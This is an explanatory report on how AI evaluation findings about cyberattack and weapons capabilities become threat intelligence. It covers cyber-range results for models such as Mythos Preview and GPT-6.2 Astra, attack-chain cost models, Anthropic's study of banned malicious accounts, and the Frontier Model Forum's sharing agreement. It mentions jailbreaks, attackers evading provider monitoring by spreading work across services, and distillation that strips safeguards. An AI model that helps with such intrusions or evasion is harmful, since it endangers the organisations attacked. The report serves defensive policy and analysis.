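# Sharing AI threat information between companies and governments: from evaluation findings to threat intelligence and mitigations

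## What separates a test result from threat intelligence?

AI threat information is what companies and governments know about how people could use AI models to do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Much of it comes from tests in which AI developers and a few government institutes try new models on dangerous tasks, often before release. Software makers, hospitals, water utilities and security agencies would want to know what these tests find, but the raw results are of little use to them until someone works out what they mean for defenders. A network administrator who hears that a new model solved 60% of a set of hacking exercises learns something about the model, but still doesn't know which of her machines to fix.

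An AI evaluation is a structured test of a model. An evaluation finding is what the test shows the model can or cannot do, including any specific flaw or method it reveals. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. Testers can't observe this directly, because they see only one performance under one set of conditions. A success is therefore good evidence of ability, while a failure may only mean that they phrased the task badly or gave the model too few tools. The computer scientist David Krueger made the same point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, saying that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk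 Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University).

### Who runs the tests, and what they get

Developers test their own models, and many large developers have published policies that tie extra safeguards to the results. Governments also test models, through the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the American center received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Outside firms and nonprofit groups also do some of the testing.

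Zhang sorts misuse tests into three methods. Automated assessments give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its answers by machine. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

To test hacking ability, testers first used multiple-choice questions, then capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They now also use cyber ranges, mock networks where the model must carry out an attack of many steps on its own. Question sets are the weakest evidence, since they measure what a model knows about security and, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), may miss an attacker's more advanced skills. Ranges are better evidence, but even good ones usually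 lack live defenders, and models soon become able to complete them. An undated essay, *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, reports that the best models could already complete every step of two ranges on some attempts, and that by the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, UK AISI was using a third, unreleased range that the models of the time had not solved.

A test result may be just a score. DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with CAISI, has 600 questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 models on it, and that they got roughly half of the answers right, with the best at about 67%. The results also showed that models mostly answered the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous, which is more useful than the score to a team that builds filters.

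A test can also reveal a specific flaw in someone's software, or a dangerous method, meaning a sequence of steps that works. Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in well-defended code. Outsiders disputed how significant they were and whether smaller models could also have found them. With a flaw, though, the software's owner can at least repair it.

### What threat intelligence is made of

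*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard American definitions. Threat information is anything that might help an organisation protect itself or notice an attacker. It becomes threat intelligence once someone has analysed it and added the context needed for a decision. In practice, that means saying who may attack, how, and against what, in a form that a defender can use.

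Threat intelligence products range from the concrete to the general. An indicator is a trace of an attack that a security system can search for, such as an internet address, the fingerprint of a malicious file or the subject line of a fraudulent email. A technique is a way of carrying out one step of an attack, and the public MITRE ATT&CK framework catalogues hundreds of them. A vulnerability notice is a short alert about a flaw in a named product, usually with advice on what to do. A strategic warning describes how the danger is changing over months or years, and goes to the people who set budgets and priorities.

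Indicators are the easiest of these to use, but they go out of date fastest because an attacker can rent a new internet address in minutes. Techniques stay useful longer. Johnson and colleagues argue that defenders who share information raise attackers' costs by forcing them to develop new techniques.

Evaluation findings fit awkwardly into this scheme. Nobody attacked anyone during the test, so there is no hostile address to block and no malicious file from a victim's machine. Zhang points out that ATT&CK and similar frameworks grew out of observed attacks and are retrospective. A tester can usually offer a flaw, a technique or a general warning. With extra work, she can also describe the traces the technique would probably leave in a victim's logs, which is about as close to an indicator as a laboratory result gets.

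### Capability is only part of a threat

Analysts commonly break a threat down into capability, intent and opportunity. An attacker must be able to carry out the attack, want to, and find an opening. Most evaluations measure only the model's contribution to the attacker's capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk" and that there is little guidance on how to combine them with the other factors.

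Zhang argues that testers make assumptions about the attacker but leave them unstated. He proposes describing the attacker before the test begins, under six headings: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The proposal is sensible, but none of the headings covers motive, so the description still leaves out intent. One case in his text shows why the attacker matters. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" towards weapons of mass destruction. This finding concerns the model in combination with a particular kind of user, and a lone amateur with the same model would pose a different problem.

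Two models with similar test scores can offer different opportunities for misuse. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored within 1.2 percentage points of one of the company's closed frontier models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology. OpenAI can monitor how people use the closed model and cut off anyone who abuses it. It cannot do either with gpt-oss-120b once people run it on their own computers, which anyone can do because the model is open-weight and free to download.

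Real attacks also succeed through openings that a hard test would never cover. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign in February 2026. The attacker reportedly got in with passwords stolen in earlier incidents, on devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. The victims would have learned very little about their exposure from a model's score on difficult exploits.

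Evidence about intent has to come from sources other than tests. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reviews several, including criminal forums, forensic work after an attack, and the usage logs that AI companies keep. The logs are the most detailed, since the company can read exactly what an attacker asked for, but they don't cover anyone running an open-weight model on private machines. Forums are full of boasting and poor information, and skilled attackers mostly stay off them. Capability findings are narrow, but these gaps are a reason to take them seriously, since a test can be run before the first attack, when there is no forensic evidence yet.

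### Five steps from a finding to protection

Turning a finding into protection takes five steps: finding the problem, judging the threat it poses, writing it up for a specific audience, acting on it, and reporting back. An invented example shows what each step involves.

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model on a mock network that includes a copy of GateLink, a product that lets engineers at water utilities log in from home. In 7 of 40 runs, the model gets past the login page without a password by sending a malformed request. The testers complete the finding by repeating the attack by hand, to make sure the flaw is in the product and not in their own set-up, and by recording the software version and how much help the model had.

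Next they judge the threat. They try an open-weight model that is already public, and it succeeds in 1 of 40 runs, so holding back their own model would only give the utilities some extra time. A scan shows about 900 GateLink devices that anyone on the internet can reach. The developer can't tell whether any hostile group is interested in water utilities, though a government agency might be able to. At this point they have high confidence in both the flaw and the opportunity to exploit it, but hardly any view on intent.

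Someone then has to write up the finding separately for each audience. GateLink's maker needs the exact request that triggers the flaw. The utilities need half a page with the affected versions, advice to switch off remote login until a fix arrives, and a pattern to search for in their logs. Officials need a couple of sentences on what models can now do to this class of product. Only the maker needs the working attack, and every extra copy is a risk. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has a checklist for writing such notices that covers how the sender obtained the information, how confident the sender is and what mitigations exist.

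A mitigation is any action that lowers the risk, and in this example no single party controls all of them. The maker can issue a patch, the utilities can turn off remote login or add a detection rule, and the developer can train its model to refuse such requests or limit who gets access. Johnson and colleagues observe that outside information is useful only as far as the recipient is equipped to act on it. Even a well-written warning may therefore fail, for example if a small utility with one part-time technician leaves it unread for a month.

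In the last step, the recipients report back. Two utilities say that the log search also flags ordinary maintenance, and the maker finds the same flaw in an older product. The testers correct the search rule, widen the alert and run the model against the patched version, which resists the attack. This step is easy to skip because everyone has other work by then, but without it the developer never learns whether the warning protected anybody.

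CISA's process is similar. Staff sort the information they receive, analyse it, combine it with other data and publish it, removing the sender's identity in the process. The playbook covers only the security of computer systems and expressly excludes "AI safety topics", which it defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. A finding that a model could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen would therefore have to be shared through another channel.

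### Sharing, reporting and responding

People use "information sharing" loosely for any message about an AI danger. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, separates three activities by what they are for, when they happen and which way the information flows. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

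Information sharing is for learning and prevention. It is continuous, usually happens before anything has gone wrong, and runs in several directions among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is for informing an authority of what has happened. A specific event triggers it, and the information goes one way, from company to government, normally by a deadline and usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering in real time, and who talks to whom depends on the case.

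The alert to the water utilities was information sharing, since the model had attacked only a copy. If a misconfigured cable had connected the mock network to the internet and the model had logged in to a real utility, the engineers who stopped the run, revoked the stolen access and called the utility would be doing incident response. If the law required a notice to a regulator, the colleague who filed it would be doing incident reporting. Information sharing would also continue, because the flaw in GateLink would still need a patch.

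The Forum insists on the difference mainly because it worries that companies will hold back if sharing information voluntarily can trigger a legal duty to report it. It also warns against setting reporting deadlines as though investigations will be finished by then, and against assuming that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond. These points are reasonable, but the Forum is an interested party, since its members are the firms that would have to report and narrow definitions of an incident suit them. The Forum has a voluntary sharing agreement among its members and takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to Frontier Model Forum slides for a NIST workshop that month.

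US agencies have since made a similar distinction. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists responding and reporting among them as separate phases. Sharing is less settled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November that uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, lists incident information sharing under future work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that NIST may update the guide by Johnson and colleagues, which is now ten years old.

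### Who may pass it on

A company that shares a finding wants to know who else will see it. Security teams handle this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that senders put on messages to show how far recipients may share them. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the standard and published the current version in August 2022. According to CISA (2023), the main changes were a new name for the most open label, previously WHITE, and an extra restriction for AMBER.

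FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. They may not pass it to anyone, including colleagues.
- TLP:AMBER may go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know. The variant TLP:AMBER+STRICT leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN may circulate within a community, but not on public channels. If the sender names no community, it means everyone who works in cyber defence.
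- TLP:CLEAR has no limit.

In the GateLink case, AMBER+STRICT would suit the working attack better than RED, because under RED the maker's security contact could not show it to the engineers who have to write the patch. The alert to the utilities could be plain AMBER, which lets a recipient share it with clients who receive security services from it, but not with contractors it hires. Many utilities rely on an outside contractor, so the developer should add express permission to pass the alert to one. The alert can become CLEAR once the patch is out. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must ask the sender.

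The US government also uses the TLP labels, and the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) restates them in plain language. The labels are a convention among people who trust each other, and FIRST stresses that they are not a formal classification scheme.

Classification is the government's system of secrecy, backed by law. It can keep a warning from the people who need it, because clearances are slow and expensive and many companies employ foreign nationals who cannot get one. Attribution is a judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who is behind an attack, and for an evaluation finding there may be nobody to name yet. Timing matters because all five steps must be finished within the head start, the period between the day defenders learn of a capability and the day attackers have it.

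## How does a test result become a defensive priority?

Security teams usually have more to fix than they have time for, so an evaluation finding helps them mainly if it changes what they do first. The main published method for using findings to set priorities comes from Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) suggests finding out which parts of a real attack the model would make cheaper and concentrating on those.

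### Finding the expensive steps

An attack chain is the sequence of steps that attackers must complete, from choosing a target to causing harm. Rodriguez and colleagues use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Attackers study the target (reconnaissance), prepare malicious software (weaponization), get it to the victim (delivery) and use a weakness to make it run (exploitation). They then gain lasting access (installation), set up a channel for sending orders (command and control), and steal or destroy what they came for (actions on objectives).

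The reasoning is economic. Some of these stages take months of skilled work, which has kept most criminals from carrying out complex attacks. A model that did the work in an afternoon would let many more people carry them out. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their approach to measuring inflation. They would track what a basket of typical attacks costs the attacker, just as a statistician tracks the price of a basket of groceries.

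To choose which attacks to include, they analysed incident records from the security firm Mandiant and more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They picked seven types of attack that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. Four are phishing, malware such as ransomware, denial of service (flooding a website until it fails) and zero-day attacks (using a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). The other three are man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting traffic between two parties), SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page that other people will open).

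Next, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how much work it would take a colleague of median skill, without AI, to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The researchers then converted days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000. Weaponization averaged about 36% of the cost, reconnaissance 19%, actions on objectives 18% (11% without SolarWinds) and installation only 3%. The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages because one or two people from a single company made the initial estimates for each case.

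The researchers then tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on skills that matter at the bottlenecks. They used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the company Pattern Labs, which had never published them, so they could not have been in the model's training data. The model was allowed 30 commands per challenge and solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection (40%), followed by developing malware (30%), gathering information (11%) and exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). It often failed because it got a command's syntax slightly wrong or kept trying small variations of an approach that didn't work. The rates for individual skills are based on very few tasks, since the exact figure for exploitation, 6.25%, corresponds to one success in 16 tasks.

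The final and least developed step turns the results into a "cost differential score", an estimate of how much the model lowers the cost of each attack. Rodriguez and colleagues publish solve rates and a heatmap of potential savings by attack stage, but no figures in days or dollars. They conclude that the model would mainly help attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that testers had paid too little attention to evasion and to staying hidden inside a network.

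That conclusion doesn't fit well with the paper's own survey. The paper says evasion matters mostly during the installation and command-and-control stages, which the experts put at about 3% and 6% of an attack's cost. An AI model that made both stages free would save attackers very little money. Defenders may still have good reason to worry about these stages, because a cheap step can be where intruders usually get caught. Accounting for that requires an estimate of each step's chance of success as well as its cost.

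The test results are also out of date. Before April 2025, no model had completed any of UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73% of them.

### Multiplying the steps

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), a team led from the nonprofit SaferAI, split nine kinds of attack into steps taken from ATT&CK. They estimated the chance of success at each step, with and without AI, and multiplied these chances because an attack succeeds only if every step does.

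Suppose an intruder has to complete four steps to get a company's customer database, with the chances of success shown in the table.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a new defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in with a stolen password | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gain administrator rights | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reach the database server | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Copy the data out before anyone intervenes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
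| **Whole attack** | **10.8%** | **28.8%** | **14.4%** |

Without AI, the attack succeeds 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 10.8% of the time. A model that is good at gaining administrator rights raises the chance of success at that step from 0.3 to 0.8, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds to 28.8%. The company then installs an alarm on large outgoing transfers, which halves the chance of getting the data out and lowers the attack's chance of success to 14.4%.

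AI makes the most difference at steps where the attacker's starting chance of success is low. Perfect help with logging in would raise the whole attack's chances by only a ninth, while perfect help with gaining administrator rights would more than triple them, so it makes sense to look for bottlenecks when predicting how a threat will grow. For defence, however, halving the chance of success at any one of the four steps halves the total. The company can therefore choose the step that it can halve most cheaply, which may not be the one that AI improved. A heatmap like DeepMind's can help predict where attackers will gain, but a defender still has to compare the costs of the available defences.

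The chance of success per attempt is only one part of the risk. Murray and colleagues also include the number of attackers, how often each one tries, and the damage from a success. In the example, 1,000 attempts without AI produce 108 thefts. If AI doubles the number of attempts, the company with the new alarm suffers 288 thefts from 2,000 attempts, the same number as it would from 1,000 AI-assisted attempts without the alarm.

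Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of the time already increased expected harm in seven of their nine scenarios. The largest estimated gains were in initial access, running malicious code, and causing the final damage. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. One weakness is that they had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people), so they had to infer AI's effect there from tests of technical hacking.

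### When the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying average success rates, as in the table, assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. In practice it does, because a company that neglects its passwords probably neglects its alarms too. Suppose two steps each work against half of all companies. Multiplication implies that both work against a quarter of them, which is right if the weaknesses are scattered at random. But if the same half has both weaknesses, both steps work against half of all companies, and multiplication understates the danger by a factor of two. It also hides that all of the danger falls on the neglected half, which is where help should go.

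*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by defining each number as the chance that a step succeeds once every earlier step has succeeded. Multiplying the numbers then gives the correct result even if the steps depend on each other. The problem returns when someone changes one number and leaves the others alone, as the table does. With AI, some intruders who would once have failed to gain administrator rights now reach the database server. They may be less skilled than the people who used to get that far unaided, in which case 0.8 and 0.5 are too high for them. Or the same model may help them with the remaining steps, in which case the figures are too low.

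Repeated steps are also connected, because intruders who have found a way to move from one machine to the next can reuse it, which makes the second move easier than the first. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a single probability that covers every use of a tactic within an attack.

If attackers can try two independent methods that work with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Suppose the intruder in the example has a second way of getting data out that works 30% of the time and doesn't trigger the alarm. Without the alarm, the last step succeeds 65% of the time and the whole AI-assisted attack succeeds 37.4% of the time. With the alarm, those chances fall to 47.5% and 27.4%. The alarm therefore cuts the risk by about a quarter, instead of the half calculated without the second route, so defenders need to know which other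 routes are open before they rely on a defence.

### UK AISI's mock company network

The Last Ones, a cyber range that UK AISI built, tests a model on a whole simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. There are nine milestones along the way, which involve stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The model can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, in each run.

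In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, was the first model to finish the test. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Anterola and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10, citing OpenAI's documentation.

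A single success shows that a model can complete the attack, but ten runs are a poor guide to how often it would succeed. For 3 successes in 10, a 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 it is about 31% to 83%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 3 versus 6 in about a quarter of such comparisons. A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of improvement, because the April version could not complete it and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 28%.

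These limits matter when a test result triggers a decision. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards once the lower end of an exact confidence interval for completing The Last Ones rises above zero. They want to prevent a single lucky run from settling the matter, but one success always lifts the lower end above zero, so in practice the rule applies whenever the model has finished at least once. They also require testers to fix the number of runs and the token budget in advance, which is more useful because a model that fails with 100 million tokens may succeed with more.

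The published totals also give a rough idea of where runs fail. In April, three of the ten runs completed all 32 steps and the average across all ten was 22, so the seven failed runs must have ended after about 18 steps on average. If every step were equally hard, a model that finished 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96% of the time, and its failed runs would end around step 12. The hard steps therefore seem to come late, though some runs may have used up their tokens. Assuming equal difficulty again, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%, so a small gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap on a test of the whole chain.

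Completing The Last Ones is much easier than attacking a defended network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. In a real attack, the model would also have to get in and go unnoticed. If it had a 50% chance of doing each, a 60% completion rate would fall to 15%. UK AISI said it could not be sure Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs. That advice was sound regardless of how the model performed in the test.

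UK AISI has since made the test harder. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The small number of runs is less of a problem here, because 12 successes out of 12 imply a success rate of at least about 76%. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

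Zero Energy still falls short of a defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists UK AISI's caveats. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' password protections. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start.

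Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped to review the network's design, issued a list of priorities based on the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to take systems off the internet unless they need to be there, deal with vulnerabilities within hours, respond quickly to suspicious activity, and disconnect old equipment that they can't patch or monitor. He acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. Much of the list concerns keeping intruders out and catching them quickly, which the range barely tested. That is a sensible way to use the result, because if models succeed almost every time once they are inside, defenders should put more weight on the steps where nobody has yet shown that models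 succeed.

### What attackers have used AI for

Tests show what models can do, and AI companies also have records of what some attackers ask them to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, producing 13,873 observations.

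Most attackers used Claude to prepare. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network they had already entered. This changed somewhat over the year, as the use of Claude to look up accounts inside victims' systems rose by 8.9% and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

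The pattern agrees with DeepMind's work in two respects. The experts in its survey rated weaponization the most resource-intensive stage, and attackers most often sought help with it. Gemini did best at avoiding detection, and 84.4% of the banned accounts used Claude for some form of evasion, more than for any other tactic. The agreement is encouraging because the data come from different companies, although DeepMind also looked at real misuse when choosing its attacks.

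In UK AISI's ranges, by contrast, moving through a network is a large part of what models do. Several factors may explain why so few attackers asked for it. The sample ends shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so these attackers were using weaker models. Some may have preferred to do this part by hand, or found that Claude refused. Tests also measure what a model can do after skilled testers have set it up, and criminals may take months to match that skill. A defender who looked only at the 6.5% would have underestimated the coming threat.

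Tests, too, miss some kinds of attack. The security company CrowdStrike argues in *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) that testers concentrate on finding and exploiting flaws because the result is easy to score. It cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which 31% began with an exploited vulnerability and the rest began in other ways, such as with stolen passwords or phishing. CrowdStrike sells the kind of data it says better tests would need, but the Verizon figures support its point that this focus is too narrow.

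### How far to trust the 832 accounts

Anthropic selected these accounts from a larger group of banned accounts because it knew enough about their activities to identify techniques, so they are not a random sample of attackers. People who hid their purpose well are probably under-represented, and those who used only other companies' models are missing. Percentages from this sample can't show whether the number of attackers is growing, although Guru and colleagues list that growth among their main findings.

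Guru and colleagues also report that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The ratings use a 0-to-100 scale, devised by Anthropic, that adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. They chose addition over multiplication so that a zero in one category wouldn't make the whole score zero. For example, the safety team still wants to know if a novice with no bad intentions accidentally creates a working computer worm.

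Adding up points makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the total is not a probability. An account with 60 points is not twice as likely to cause harm as one with 30, and Guru and colleagues say that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scale itself may explain another part, because lateral movement and similar techniques carry the most weight. A shift towards work inside networks would therefore raise the ratings even if attackers did no more damage. Guru and colleagues checked one component, technical skill, and found that removing it hardly changed the ranking, but outsiders without the logs can't rescore the accounts under different weights.

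The findings about technique are more useful to defenders than the risk ratings. Security teams have often judged attackers by how many techniques they use. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, so the count no longer separates them well. The state-sponsored group GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although its range of techniques was similar to that of many medium-risk attackers. It differed from them by having an AI agent link the steps together and carry them out, which ATT&CK has no entry for.

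In response to the study, Anthropic expanded its detection systems to look for the techniques that high-risk accounts used, and its most capable models now block requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft. An AI developer is well placed to interfere with the early steps of an attack, because a target such as a hospital can't see someone writing malware on a computer abroad. The hospital can watch its own network for lateral movement, which is rare in the data but was the strongest marker of a high-risk account.

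### Will this view of attackers last?

Anthropic could do this study only because the attackers used its service. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that skilled attackers are likely to leave such services for models that nobody monitors. It names three developments that could each cause this: open-weight models could become about as cost-effective as commercial ones, safeguards on commercial models could become too strict to work around, or attackers could find that they don't need the best models for most attacks. A weaker model may be good enough if they let it run for longer or build better tools around it. Attackers who stay with commercial services can divide a job among several providers, so each company sees only part of it.

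The argument is plausible, and it implies a trade-off, because the better a company gets at blocking attackers, the more reason they have to go where it can't observe them. But this is a judgement about the next few years, and the essay doesn't include any measurement of how many attackers have already left. Anthropic's data can't answer that question, since everyone in the sample was still using Claude. Attackers may also stay if commercial models remain clearly better at the hardest steps.

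Investigations after an attack could fill some of the gap. Security researchers have sometimes gained access to an attacker's servers and found detailed records of how the attacker used AI. Malware that sends requests to a language model while it runs also leaves evidence. The essay predicts that such evidence will become scarcer as models get better at concealing it, and notes that US victims report only about 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

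The essay gives a more hopeful outlook for tests, provided that testers can keep building harder ones. Defenders would then know a fair amount about what models can do but much less about what attackers do with them. DeepMind's method would also work less well, because it relies on records of real misuse to decide which attacks to study and which steps to test.

To slow the loss, the essay recommends research into recognising AI-driven attacks from the traces they leave, and decoy systems that attract AI agents and record their behaviour. It also calls for governments to set up an exchange where AI developers, cloud companies and others would pool what they see. If someone spread an attack across three providers, the exchange might recognise the pieces as the work of one attacker.

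## Who passes findings to whom?

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement that is the closest thing AI developers have to a common exchange for findings. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Governments, infrastructure operators and the makers of most ordinary software don't belong to the Forum, so findings have to reach them some other way, usually through an arrangement with an individual agency.

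### Between developers

The Frontier Model Forum started with informal briefings. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), it helped alert researchers at other companies after Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and after OpenAI published threat intelligence reports. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent a year working out what the companies could share and what legal protection they would need.

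The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information. The table shows how they apply to the invented GateLink test, in which a developer's unreleased model broke into a login product that water utilities use.

| Category | What it covers | GateLink example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in AI models and ways around their safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data | A prompt that gets the model to attack the login page after it has refused |
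| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or to manipulate them, including who is trying and how | A group that tries to steal the unreleased model |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, helping with weapons of mass destruction, or acting autonomously | The model gets past the login page in 7 of 40 runs |

The flaw in GateLink itself doesn't fit any of these categories well, because the agreement covers weaknesses in AI models and attacks on them. The developer could tell five competitors that models have learned to break into this kind of product, but the company that can repair the product would not be among those told.

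The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security. Companies may use the information to improve their safeguards, monitoring and threat detection, plan for incidents, and design evaluations. They may also use it to create synthetic training data that fixes known safety gaps, do safety research, write internal policies, and repair weaknesses in their own systems. A company that heard about the GateLink result could therefore run the same test on its own model, train the model to refuse such requests, and search its logs for customers who had made them. The list does not mention warning anyone outside the Forum.

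These limits make sense because the six companies compete, and each would be unlikely to admit a weakness that the others could use to win customers. The Forum also has to keep the exchange within antitrust law. But because of the limits, the agreement mostly helps AI companies protect their own models, and defenders elsewhere benefit only indirectly.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* gives the results of the first year. Members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements"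 at member companies.

Outsiders have little evidence beyond these statements. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit group that grades AI companies on safety, said the details of how the agreement is implemented and used were unclear. The update confirms that members share information, but it doesn't give the number of items shared, how long recipients took to act on them, or an example of an attack that a shared warning stopped. The Forum could publish totals and typical response times without revealing any jailbreaks, and these figures would be much better evidence than its own description of the results as promising.

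Sharing should help most against campaigns that touch several companies at once. One example is adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own "student" model on the answers of a more powerful one, in breach of the developer's terms of service. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, described this problem to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The student picks up the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if the rival releases it openly, anyone can misuse it (Meserole, 2026). Companies that share their findings are more likely to notice such a campaign.

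Yet Meserole also asked the government for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The companies had signed the agreement more than a year earlier, but they apparently still had legal doubts about using it to share information on distillation, one of its most obvious uses.

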